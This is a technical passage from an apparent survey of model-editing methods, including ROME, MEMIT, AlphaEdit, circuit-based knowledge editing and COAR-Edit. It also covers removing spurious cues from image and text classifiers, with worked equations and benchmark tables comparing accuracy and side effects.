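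The other quantities are $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25,\,1)$ and $k_*^\top C^{-1}k_* = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25$. Dividing gives $\Lambda = (0,2)/1.25 = (0,\,1.6)$, and the new matrix is

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.25&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.4&2.6\end{pmatrix}$$

| Key | Output before | Output after | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
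| $(1,1)$, the edited key | $(1,1)$ | $(1,3)$ | 2.0 |
| $(1,0)$, common | $(1,0)$ | $(1,0.4)$ | 0.4 |
| $(0,1)$, rare | $(0,1)$ | $(0,2.6)$ | 1.6 |

The edited key gives exactly $(1,3)$. The rare key's output changes four times as much as the common key's, although both keys have the same dot product with $k_*$. An edit that ignored $C$ would change both outputs by 1. If each key is counted as often as it occurs, the total squared change is $4 \times 0.4^2 + 1.6^2 = 3.2$ with $C$ and $4 \times 1^2 + 1^2 = 5$ without it.

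ROME therefore protects facts that are common in the sample at the expense of rare ones. This is sensible on average, but an obscure fact has little protection if its key resembles the edited fact's key.

### Where attribution enters

ROME edits a layer chosen from averaged traces and doesn't trace the fact it is about to change. Meng and colleagues used the same layer for every edit to GPT-2 XL. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the default is layer 6, which also comes from averaged traces (Hase and colleagues, *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023).

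A fixed layer avoids some of the noise in individual traces, whose peak can move when the wording changes. But the edit can't adapt to an unusual fact. For Windows Media Player, ROME would take its key from the last token of the name, even though the first token is the decisive one.

Researchers sometimes edit a default set of layers instead of choosing layers for each model. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, for example, follows earlier work in editing layers 4 to 8 of both Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B. The layers with the largest traced effects also may not be the best ones to edit, since later tests found that a layer's traced effect was only weakly related to how well editing it worked.

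### MEMIT

ROME changes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which changes thousands of facts at once and spreads the edits over several layers.

Within a layer, MEMIT replaces ROME's strict constraint with a second squared error, so the new pairs compete with the old ones. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the main difference between the two objectives. Stacking the new keys in $K_1$, and the differences between the wanted and current outputs in $R$, gives

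$$\Delta = RK_1^\top\big(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top\big)^{-1}$$

Here $C_0$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over sampled keys, multiplied by a weight that the editor chooses, typically 15,000. A larger weight protects old associations more. ROME has no such setting because any constant multiplying $C$ cancels out of its formula.

With $C_0 = C$, MEMIT's formula gives an output of $(1,\,2.11)$ for the edited key in the worked example, instead of $(1,3)$. The output for the common key changes by 0.22 and the output for the rare one by 0.89, so the edit and the disturbance are both a little over half as large as before.

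For GPT-J, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues chose layers 3 to 8, again from averaged traces. To spread a fact over these layers, MEMIT works as follows:

1. Use gradient descent to find a vector $z$ that would produce the new answer if it replaced the residual stream at the subject's last token after layer 8.
2. Start with layer 3 and compute what is still missing, $z - h^{(8)}$. There are six layers left to edit, so change layer 3 to supply one sixth of it.
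3. Run the model again, because the change to layer 3 has altered the keys in the layers above.
4. Change layer 4 to supply one fifth of what is still missing, layer 5 to supply one quarter, and so on. Layer 8 has to supply all that remains.

If every layer produced exactly its share, each would contribute one sixth of the total. In practice, the least-squares solution produces less than this, as in the example, and the later layers make up some of the difference.

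### AlphaEdit

MEMIT balances storing new facts against preserving old ones. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) try to avoid this trade-off by allowing only changes that don't affect a sample of existing knowledge.

They collect the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix $K_0$ and compute the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$. An eigenvector with an eigenvalue of zero is a direction that none of these keys uses. With those eigenvectors as the columns of $\hat U$, the projection $P = \hat U\hat U^\top$ removes everything except the unused directions, so $PK_0 = 0$. Any change of the form $\Delta P$ therefore leaves the sampled outputs alone:

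$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

AlphaEdit then chooses $\Delta$ to fit the new facts while penalizing both the size of the change and any alteration to the outputs for previously edited facts. The rest of the procedure is the same as in MEMIT.

In the worked example, both directions are in use, so AlphaEdit could not change the matrix. If the key $(0,1)$ never occurred, $C$ would be $\mathrm{diag}(4,0)$ and the second direction would be free. Without the penalty on size, the new matrix would then be $\mathrm{diag}(1,3)$, which returns $(1,3)$ for the edited key and leaves the output for $(1,0)$ unchanged.

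In real models, the eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat those up to 0.01 as zero. This makes the protection approximate even for the sampled facts, and facts outside the sample have no guarantee of protection. A new key that lies mostly in protected directions is also hard to edit, because the edit can use only the small part that remains after projection.

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* treats ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit as cases of one objective, with one weight on fitting the new pairs and another on preserving the old ones. MEMIT uses finite weights. The objective gives ROME's exact constraint as the first weight goes to infinity, and AlphaEdit's projection as the second weight goes to infinity.

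### Original results

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their set of 21,919 false facts. An edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The benchmark also tests rephrasings, and it checks that the old answer is still more probable for nearby subjects, such as other landmarks in Seattle.

| Method, GPT-2 XL | New answer wins (%) | New answer wins on rephrasings (%) | Old answer wins for nearby subjects (%) |
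|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only one of these methods to do well on all three measures. After it changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as working with "a fellow physician" but still placed Robert Millikan, another physicist, in astronomy and astrophysics. Volunteers compared ROME's text with text from limited fine-tuning, and more often judged ROME's to be more consistent with the new fact but somewhat less fluent. The edit also works in only one direction, so changing the Space Needle's stored location doesn't change what the model names as Seattle's iconic landmark.

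In the main test of MEMIT, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues inserted 10,000 correct facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, into GPT-J. The edited model answered 96.7% of the questions correctly, and 89.7% when they were reworded. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell only slightly, from 27.0% to 26.6%. When they applied ROME 10,000 times in a row instead, the model answered only 21.0% of questions about the edited facts correctly, and 0.9% of unrelated ones.

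Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B. The new answer became more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit, compared with 65.7% with MEMIT and 64.4% with ROME. On GPT-J, MEMIT already reached 98.6%, which left little room for improvement on that measure. Even with AlphaEdit, the score for nearby subjects in Llama 3 fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, so the projection evidently doesn't protect everything that CounterFact tests.

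### Results on newer models

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) got nearly the same scores as Fang and colleagues on the original three models. They then made 2,000 CounterFact edits, in batches of 100, to models the original paper had not covered. Each cell gives the score before and after editing, in per cent.

| Model | New answer wins | New answer wins on rephrasings | Old answer wins for nearby subjects |
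|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2 → 97.5 | 13.6 → 90.9 | 87.1 → 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.7 → 99.8 | 18.8 → 88.8 | 84.0 → 80.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12.8 → 45.3 | 16.6 → 48.2 | 86.1 → 55.2 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 46.4 → 48.9 | 45.0 → 50.0 | 54.5 → 49.7 |

These scores compare two answers, so a model that has lost all knowledge of the subject would score about 50% in every column. After editing, Gemma 2 scored close to that, which suggests the edits damaged the model rather than just failing to change the fact. On zsRE, its accuracy on unrelated questions also fell from 12.4% to 0.5%. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is a normalisation step that Gemma 2 applies after each MLP layer. This step rescales the layer's output before it is added to the residual stream, but AlphaEdit assumes the change reaches the stream unaltered.

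The Phi-3 result is weaker evidence against AlphaEdit because the unedited model was already near 50% and gave Paris and Berlin about the same probability in a simple check. Suresh and Hariharan blame the way Phi-3 combines several weight matrices into one, but a fault in how the test handles this model seems at least as likely.

For Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, the best figures come from *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*. It derives a version of MEMIT that makes one edit at a time. For a single layer with fixed keys and values, this version gives the same weights as a joint edit of all the facts so far. After 1,000 edits, the results were as follows.

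| Dataset | Gives the new answer (%) | Gives it on rephrasings (%) | Keeps the original output on unrelated prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 |
| zsRE | 94.8 | 89.1 | 38.2 |

The CounterFact row isn't comparable with the earlier tables because the new answer must be the model's top choice here, which is stricter than beating one alternative. Still, an edit that carries over to only about half of the rephrasings is a poor correction. The model did better on general abilities, with 72.5% accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

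The basic edit still works on some recent models, but not on every architecture. Long runs of edits are harder. In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), MEMIT scored close to zero after such runs.

### Editing a traced circuit

ROME's edits often fail when a question requires combining the new fact with another one. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) argue that they fail because ROME changes the components that store the fact but not the ones that use it. Their method, MCircKE, traces each fact separately and trains only the components it finds.

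Suppose the editor wants to change the nationality of the football coach Fernando Santos. MCircKE starts with a prompt that uses this fact in a longer chain, asking for the head of state of his country of citizenship. ChatGPT writes a matching prompt about Lionel Messi. The method then scores every connection through which one component's output reaches another component's input:

$$\phi(e) \approx \big(x_e^{\text{clean}} - x_e^{\text{corrupt}}\big)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_e}\bigg|_{j/m}$$

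Here $x_e$ is the activation passing along connection $e$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. This is attribution patching with the slope averaged over several points between the two prompts, as in integrated gradients. Zhao and colleagues use five points. Averaging reduces the errors that saturation causes.

MCircKE keeps the connections with the largest scores, positive or negative: 4,000 in GPT-2 Large and 10,000 in GPT-2 XL. Together with the components they join, these form the circuit. For each weight matrix in the circuit, it freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them,

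$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices, so the addition has a rank of at most $r = 32$. This is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a common way to fine-tune large models cheaply. Matrices outside the circuit don't change. The training example states only the new fact, not the longer chain.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on MQuAKE, a benchmark that pairs edits with questions that take two to four steps to answer. CaKE, the strongest alternative, fine-tunes the model on extra multi-step questions about the new fact. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

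| Method | GPT-2 Large, multi-step | GPT-2 XL, multi-step | GPT-J, multi-step | GPT-J, single fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 15.0 | 12.5 | 23.2 | 52.5 |
| LoRA on the full model | 24.1 | 25.6 | 9.8 | 47.6 |
| CaKE | 35.0 | 40.5 | 56.3 | 85.3 |
| MCircKE | 50.4 | 49.0 | 59.3 | 85.2 |

The circuit seems to matter. In a separate test on 1,000 cases, GPT-2 Large answered 67.7% of multi-step questions correctly after editing with MCircKE, compared with 39.3% when the researchers trained every component, 26.0% when they trained only the MLP layers, and 15.1% when they trained a random set of connections the same size as the circuit.

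MCircKE's advantage over CaKE may not carry over to larger models, since it shrinks from 15 percentage points on GPT-2 Large to 8 on GPT-2 XL and 3 on GPT-J. MCircKE's tracing prompt is also built from the chain of facts in the benchmark case, so the method uses information about the kind of question it will be tested on. ROME doesn't use this information, and someone correcting a fact in practice may not know which follow-up questions people will ask.

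The evidence on side effects is thin. Accuracy on two general benchmarks moved by at most 0.24 points, but these scores would hardly change even if an edit altered facts about other football coaches. Zhao and colleagues tested only single edits. Tracing a new circuit for every fact also adds computation, though circuits for different facts overlapped more than random sets did, so they may be reusable.

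### Attributing the effects of finished edits

Causal tracing examines the model before an edit, whereas *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) examines what the edit changed. The paper compares about 50 successful and 50 failed edits for each of four methods: ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and in-context editing, which puts the new fact in the prompt.

They score a component by how much its output raises the log-probability of an answer $y$ when the model adds it to the residual stream $h$:

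$$S(y) = \log\frac{P(y \mid h + u)}{P(y \mid h)}$$

Here $u$ is the output of the attention heads or the MLP in one layer, and the model's final layer converts the stream into probabilities. The score in the edited model minus the score in the original model is the edit's effect on that component's contribution.

In successful edits, attention in the middle and late layers promoted the new answer most, while attention and MLP layers together suppressed the old one. ROME and MEMIT change only MLP weights in earlier layers, but a large role for attention is still expected if the edits work as Meng and colleagues intended. ROME writes the new fact at the last token of the subject, whereas Cao and colleagues compute the scores at the last token of the prompt, and only attention can move information from one token to another.

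Cao and colleagues used these results to design MEGA, which steers activations and leaves the weights unchanged. For each fact, they collect activations from prompts that lead to the old answer and prompts that lead to the new one, and compress them to 512 dimensions. They then fit a linear map that turns the first set into the second. When a new prompt is close enough to the edited fact, the model applies this map in a range of middle and late layers, where the attention output joins the residual stream; otherwise it runs as usual.

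MEGA builds on SAKE, an earlier method that steers only the last layer and doesn't use attribution. The table gives results in per cent for 120 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, each made separately. The last two columns use prompts that dispute the new answer, mildly in the first and more strongly in the second.

| Method | New answer | Rephrasings | Unrelated facts | Mild dispute | Strong dispute |
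|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100 | 80 | 86 | 36 | 7 |
| SAKE | 99 | 85 | 83 | 99 | 99 |
| MEGA | 99 | 93 | 87 | 100 | 100 |

MEGA's largest advantage over ROME is in the last two columns, but SAKE has nearly the same advantage without using attribution. The difference between MEGA and SAKE is a fairer measure of what attribution adds, and it is 8 points on rephrasings and 4 on unrelated facts.

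Even that difference may not come from choosing the layers by attribution. Steering layers 15 to 40, the range Cao and colleagues selected for these edits, gave an average score of 95.8%, but steering only the last 17 layers gave the same average. Steering the first 26 layers gave only 59.8%, so Cao and colleagues were right to use attribution to exclude the early layers, but the range they chose was not the only good one.

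The results were also less favourable on a set of facts about well-known people and things, which tests whether an edit carries over to related facts. On Llama 2 7B, ROME averaged 50% on this set and MEGA averaged 42%.

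## Switching off the components that carry a cue

A spurious cue may only need to be removed, whereas a wrong fact has to be replaced. A bird classifier that relies on the background has usually learned something about the birds too. If some of its components carry the background and others carry the bird, ablating the background components should leave a classifier that relies on the bird. COAR scores also predict the effects of ablation more directly than those of other edits.

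### COAR-Edit

Shah and colleagues turn COAR scores into an edit in four steps:

1. Choose a few target examples, where the output should change, and a few reference examples, where it should stay the same. For Waterbirds, they used 10 training images of waterbirds on land as targets and 10 images from the other groups as references.
2. Run COAR on every example to get a score for each component.
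3. Compare each component's scores on the two sets with a t-score.
4. Ablate the $k$ components with the lowest t-scores. To make the model worse on the targets, ablate the $k$ highest instead.

The t-score of component $i$ is

$$\tau_i = \frac{\mu_i(T) - \mu_i(R)}{\sqrt{\dfrac{\sigma_i^2(T)}{|T|} + \dfrac{\sigma_i^2(R)}{|R|}}}$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the component's COAR scores over the targets $T$ or the references $R$. Suppose a filter has a mean score of −0.4 on 20 targets and +0.1 on 20 references, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on both. Then

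$$\tau = \frac{-0.4 - 0.1}{\sqrt{0.04/20 + 0.04/20}} = \frac{-0.5}{0.063} \approx -7.9$$

A negative COAR score means the filter lowers the margin of the correct class, so ablating this filter should raise the margin by about 0.4 on the targets and lower it by about 0.1 on the references.

Dividing by the spread ranks a consistent effect above a larger but erratic one. A filter with means of −0.8 and +0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 gets a t-score of only −2.8. The t-score depends on the difference between the two means, not on their signs. A filter with means of +0.1 on the targets and +0.6 on the references would also score −7.9, although ablating it should lower the margin on both sets. A very negative t-score therefore doesn't guarantee that an ablation is safe, and the editor still has to check accuracy on both sets.

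### Five tests of COAR-Edit

Shah and colleagues tried the method on five kinds of fault, using two datasets for the third.

| Test | Model | Components ablated | Result on the targeted examples | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one image | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 3 of 22,720 | "Keyboard" becomes "ballpoint pen" | Average margin unchanged |
| Forget one class | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 8 of 22,720 | Accuracy 66% → 20% | Overall accuracy preserved |
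| Worst group, Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 210 of 22,720 | Accuracy 64% → 83% | Average accuracy no lower |
| Worst group, CelebA | ResNet-50 | 26 of 22,720 | Accuracy 47% → 85% | Test accuracy falls by 5% |
| Backdoor | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 25 of 2,306 | Accuracy 37% → 84% | Other images change by at most 1% |
| Misleading text | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 300 of 82,944 | Accuracy 51% → 89% | Images without text unaffected |

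In the first test, the target was a single misclassified image and the references were 50 random ones. Shah and colleagues repeated this for every image that the network got wrong in the ImageNet validation set. They could correct each one, with a median drop in accuracy of at most 0.2%. The validation set has 50,000 images, so a drop of 0.2 percentage points would add a net 100 errors to correct one image. The images whose margins changed most, in either direction, looked similar to the target, such as other pen-like objects for the ballpoint pen. The edits mostly removed filters in the network's last few layers.

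The class to forget was "chain-link fence". The edit, based on 10 images of fences, also worked on a separate collection of sketches. Three other classes needed 15 filters each.

In CelebA, the model is least accurate on blond men. The edit raised the average accuracy over the four groups from 84% to 90%, but accuracy on the whole test set fell. Blond men are rare, so a small loss in a large group can outweigh a large gain for them in overall accuracy.

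For the backdoor test, Shah and colleagues put a blue square on half of the training images of aeroplanes, and the network learned to associate the square with that class. Adding the square to test images lowered accuracy from 89% to 37%. The edit used ten training images with and without the square. It raised the correlation between the network's outputs on the two versions of an image from 0.41 to 0.92, so it made the network less sensitive to the square rather than just pushing predictions away from "aeroplane".

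The last test used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing it with a text for each class. Adding a word such as "taxi" or "twitter" to a picture of a household object easily misleads it. The researchers used images with digitally added words to choose which weight rows to ablate. Ablating those rows raised accuracy from 54% to 86% on photographs with real written words, which is good evidence that the edit removed a general sensitivity to text.

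Shah and colleagues say that ablation is probably not the most effective way to edit a model. If a filter carries both feathers and waves, for example, ablation can't remove one and keep the other. The researchers used only ablation because they wanted to test whether the scores were useful, and they suggest combining the scores with fine-tuning for more precise edits. The results don't show that accurate scores were necessary, since edits based on weaker attributions might have worked too.

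### Attention heads in CLIP

Other methods choose different units to remove. *Locate-Then-Correct*, or LTC, which Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Debiasing CLIP*, works on attention heads and needs no random ablations. CLIP's vector for an image is a sum of contributions from heads and MLP layers, and its score for a class is the similarity between that vector and the vector for a text. One can therefore compute directly how much a head's output $z_h$ favours class $y$ over the other class $\bar y$:

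$$V_h = \langle z_h, t_y\rangle - \langle z_h, t_{\bar y}\rangle$$

Here $t_y$ and $t_{\bar y}$ are the text vectors, and $z_h$ has been projected into the same space. This measures only the head's direct effect on the output, not its effect through later layers.

Yeo and colleagues then look at images in which the bird and the background don't match. CLIP gets some of these right and some wrong. Heads that matter more in the mistakes probably carry the background, while heads that matter more in the correct predictions probably carry the bird. LTC replaces the output of the background heads with their average over the dataset. It also strengthens the bird heads. A language model lists visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds, each difference gives a direction $u$ in the text space, and the edit is

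$$z_h \leftarrow z_h + u\,\frac{\langle z_h, u\rangle}{\langle u, u\rangle}$$

This doubles the part of the head's output that lies along $u$.

The table gives the percentage worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for three sizes of CLIP. Ortho-Cali is an earlier method that removes the cue from the text vectors. JTT ("just train twice") trains a classifier, then trains a second one with more weight on the examples the first got wrong.

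| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited CLIP | 49.7 | 44.5 | 50.3 |
| Ortho-Cali | 68.1 | 73.3 | 18.1 |
| LTC | 73.3 | 74.6 | 71.3 |
| LTC, with CLIP's own guesses for the group labels | 61.8 | 75.5 | 73.7 |
| JTT | 72.3 | 81.6 | 85.7 |
| JTT and LTC | 86.4 | 89.6 | 89.1 |

LTC is the most dependable of the methods that need no training, but on the two larger models it performs much worse than JTT. Combining the two works best, so editing heads can improve results even after training. LTC also reduced gender bias in recognising occupations. In the ten most biased occupations, the gap in accuracy between men and women fell from 74.0 to 10.0 points for the smallest model and from 67.7 to 27.4 for the largest. On CounterAnimal, a dataset of animals in unusual surroundings, using the background heads found on Waterbirds raised accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.1 points.

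Yeo and colleagues found that ablating the background heads helped, but strengthening the bird heads helped considerably more. Applying both changes to random heads gave poor results.

They also found that some heads recognise the background, while others link it to the type of bird. LTC picks out the second kind. Ablating those heads left CLIP fairly good at naming the background, whereas ablating the heads that recognise backgrounds made it much worse at this. Removing only the link is better for a model that people use for many tasks. For gender, the same heads did both.

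### Features that people can judge

COAR-Edit and LTC both need examples that break the correlation, and some datasets have none. If every waterbird in the data were on water, nobody could assemble a target set of waterbirds on land.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, proposed a method for this situation called SHIFT, which relies on human judgement instead. It needs components that people can interpret, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. SHIFT therefore uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations $h$ as a combination of many features $z$, of which only a few are active at a time:

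$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad h \approx W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The features often correspond to recognisable concepts. SHIFT scores them by their effect on the classifier's output and selects those with the largest effects. A person then reads texts that activate each selected feature and judges whether it is relevant to the task. SHIFT ablates the features the person judged irrelevant and, optionally, trains the classifier further on the original data.

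Marks and colleagues tested this on Bias in Bios, a set of professional biographies. Their training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. SHIFT found 67 important features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including features that promote words associated with women.

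On balanced test data, ablating those features raised accuracy in predicting profession from 61.9% to 88.5%, and worst-group accuracy from 24.4% to 76.0%. Accuracy in predicting gender from the classifier's output fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, where 50% is chance. The researchers also used the balanced data to choose the 55 features with the most influence on gender predictions. Ablating these gave the same 88.5% for profession but a worst-group accuracy of only 62.9%, so human judgement did at least as well as selection using the balanced data's labels, which SHIFT doesn't need. Choosing 55 neurons the same way gave a worst-group accuracy of 41.5%.

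Later tests are less favourable to ablation alone. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the task with two larger models in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*. The table gives worst-group accuracy as a percentage.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 24.4 | 4.1 | 23.4 |
| SHIFT, ablation only | 76.0 | 43.7 | 67.9 |
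| SHIFT, then retraining the classifier | 89.0 | 92.4 | 90.3 |
| Sparse linear probe on autoencoder features | 70.0 | 87.5 | 91.0 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 91.4 | 91.7 | 90.5 |

One can also ask what share of the possible improvement an edit achieves. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, use the measure

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{original}}}$$

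where each $A$ is accuracy in predicting the profession. With the figures from Yin and colleagues, ablation alone achieved 86% of the possible improvement on Pythia, but only 13% on the smaller Gemma model and 25% on the larger one.

Retraining closed nearly all of the gap, even though the training data still contained only male professors and female nurses. With most of the gender features gone, the new classifier had to fit the labels using features related to the profession. The ablation still matters, because the original classifier was trained on the same data without it and relied on gender. But on the largest model, the simpler sparse probe did just as well.

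Yin and colleagues also replaced SHIFT's causal scores with a sparse linear regression from the features to the labels, while a person still decided which features to remove. For Gemma 2 9B, this version took 107 seconds instead of 908, not counting the person's time, and worst-group accuracy without retraining was slightly higher, at 69.8%. A faster correlational ranking may be good enough if a person will inspect the candidates anyway.

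That inspection is the hardest part to scale. Karvonen and colleagues replaced the person with a language model, whose ratings agreed only moderately with human ones. Results with and without the language model's filter were closely correlated, at 0.81. Training the autoencoders also takes a lot of computation, although it only has to be done once per model.

### Editing one weight or one direction

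In *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) edit only one weight. They copy the classifier and train only the copy's last layer to recognise the cue, such as water or land. They then score each weight in that layer by combining its activations and gradients, with a correction for how evenly these are spread over the classes. The highest-scoring weight shows which connection carries the cue, and they edit the corresponding weight in the original classifier.

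If $w$ is the list of weights for the class and $w_j$ is the one to edit, its replacement is

$$w_j' = -\frac{\|w\|^2 - w_j^2 + 1}{w_j}$$

This makes the new decision boundary perpendicular to the old one. For $w = (2, 1)$, the edit changes the first weight to $-(5 - 4 + 1)/2 = -1$. The vectors $(2, 1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1, -1)$, where the last entry belongs to the class score, are perpendicular because their dot product is zero.

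A full replacement is usually far too strong, so Hakemi and colleagues apply only a fraction $r$ of it:

$$w_j^{\text{new}} = r\,w_j' + (1 - r)\,w_j$$

A layer with thousands of small weights shows why. If $\|w\|^2 = 1$ and $w_j = 0.05$, the full replacement is about −40. Even with $r = 0.13$, the new weight is about −5, so an activation that slightly favoured the class now counts heavily against it. The edit therefore probably works by offsetting the cue carried by other activations, not by removing the cue.

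Whatever the mechanism, worst-group accuracy rose from 75.3% to 93.2% on Waterbirds and from 48.8% to 84.9% on CelebA. It also rose from 62.1% to 78.3% on MetaShift, where the furniture and objects that appear with cats and dogs differ between training and testing.

The method needs images labelled for the cue, and choosing $r$ by Hakemi and colleagues' procedure requires knowing the accuracy for each group, so their description of the method as free of group labels is true only in a narrow sense. For CelebA, they trained the gender classifier on all 202,599 images in the dataset, including the test images. The method can also fail when a cue has no features of its own. In a test on handwritten digits, it could not fully remove the digit 3, probably because 3 shares many features with 8.

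Removing a direction in the activations is a compromise between one weight and many filters. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, which scaled up SpRAy, also introduced Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). One version fits a linear classifier to the activations of images with and without an artefact, such as a source tag. This gives a direction $v$ of length 1, and the edit projects it out:

$$h' = h - v\,v^\top(h - \bar h)$$

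Here $\bar h$ is the average activation for images without the artefact. Every image then has the same value along $v$, so a linear layer can no longer use that direction to detect the tag. Unlike ablating filters, this can remove a cue spread thinly over many filters, but it also removes any useful information that lies along $v$.

### Comparison with retraining

Two alternatives to these edits are last-layer retraining, usually known as DFR, and group-robust training, or Group DRO. DFR keeps the network's features and fits a new final layer to held-out data in which every group is equally common. It works because ordinary training often produces good bird features but gives them too little weight. Group DRO, introduced by Sagawa and colleagues, minimises the worst-group loss.

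The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after, in per cent. The last three rows come from Hakemi and colleagues and start from the same accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Labels for the cue or group | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COAR-Edit | 64 → 83 | 47 → 85 | 20 to 40 images, and a validation set to choose $k$ | Many forward passes for each of those images |
| LTC (ViT-L/14) | 44.5 → 74.6 | Not tested | Validation set | Forward passes on the validation set |
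| Single weight | 75.3 → 93.2 | 48.8 → 84.9 | Images labelled for the cue, and groups to choose $r$ | Training a last layer to detect the cue |
| Last-layer retraining | 75.3 → 92.9 | 48.8 → 88.3 | Validation set | Fitting a last layer |
| Group-robust training | 75.3 → 91.4 | 48.8 → 88.9 | Every training and validation image | Full training run |

Published results for group-robust training on Waterbirds vary so much that differences of a few points between papers mean little. Shah and colleagues call their gains comparable to those of specialised methods, which seems fair for CelebA and somewhat generous for Waterbirds.

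Last-layer retraining is at least as accurate here as COAR-Edit and needs about the same labels, counting the validation set used to choose $k$. It also takes far less computation. If Shah and colleagues used 100,000 random ablations, as they did for ImageNet, scoring 20 Waterbirds images took 2 million forward passes, or 417 passes through the training set of 4,795 images. A training step takes roughly three times as much computation as a forward pass, so scoring alone would take as much computation as about 140 epochs of training. With a fifth as many ablations, it would still take as much as 28 epochs.

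COAR-Edit might do better than last-layer retraining when only a few dozen labelled images exist, because fitting a new last layer to 20 images would risk overfitting. Testing this would require giving both methods the same images and choosing $k$ without a larger validation set. COAR-Edit can also correct faults that don't involve groups, as the tests on forgetting and misleading text show. The case for removing components is clearest in SHIFT's setting, where no available data break the correlation, so last-layer and group-robust training have nothing to balance.

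### How much to remove

Karvonen and colleagues say that how many features to remove is an open problem, and there is no formula for the number of filters either. Shah and colleagues chose $k$ by tracking worst-group accuracy on a validation set. Once the t-scores have been computed, testing another $k$ takes only one pass through that set, so it is practical to try 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, then search more finely around the best value. Stopping at the first $k$ that brings no improvement can miss a better one, because ablating redundant filters may have no visible effect until all of them are ablated.

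With only 133 worst-group images in the Waterbirds validation set, an accuracy of 83% has a standard error of about 3 points, so small differences in accuracy are not a good reason to prefer one value of $k$ over another. The editor should also report results on separate test images, because the best of many values of $k$ will look better on the validation set than it really is.

The right amount to remove differs between methods. COAR-Edit removed about 0.1% of the filters for CelebA, while *Out of Spuriousity* (2024), which prunes individual parameters to find a subnetwork that relies less on the cue, got its best results on the same dataset by removing 40% to 50% of the parameters. For sparse autoencoders, *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) tried removing between 1 and 200 features. In *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), most types of autoencoder did worse at removing a cue as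 their number of features grew, even when the researchers varied how many features they ablated. This is probably because a larger autoencoder splits a concept such as gender into many narrow features, and ablation misses some of them. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together, generally improved with size.

Removing too much can show up in several ways:

- **The worst group changes.** As Hakemi and colleagues increased $r$ on MetaShift, the worst group switched from dogs to cats. On Waterbirds, the equivalent would be a classifier that does worse on waterbirds on water than on waterbirds on land, which means that it now uses the background in reverse.
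- **The output predicts the cue worse than chance.** On balanced data with two genders, accuracy well below 50% in predicting gender is a sign of over-correction, as Yin and colleagues point out. An accuracy of 40% carries as much information about gender as one of 60%.
- **Average accuracy falls along with worst-group accuracy.** In *Out of Spuriousity*, both dropped once pruning went beyond 70% of the parameters. By then the edit is removing what the network needs for the task itself.

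A drop in average accuracy alone is harder to interpret. If the test data share the training set's correlation, a classifier that stops using the cue should lose some accuracy on the groups where the cue helped. This may explain part of the 5% drop on CelebA. To distinguish this loss from general damage, one can check accuracy within each group or use paired inputs to test whether the output still changes with the cue.

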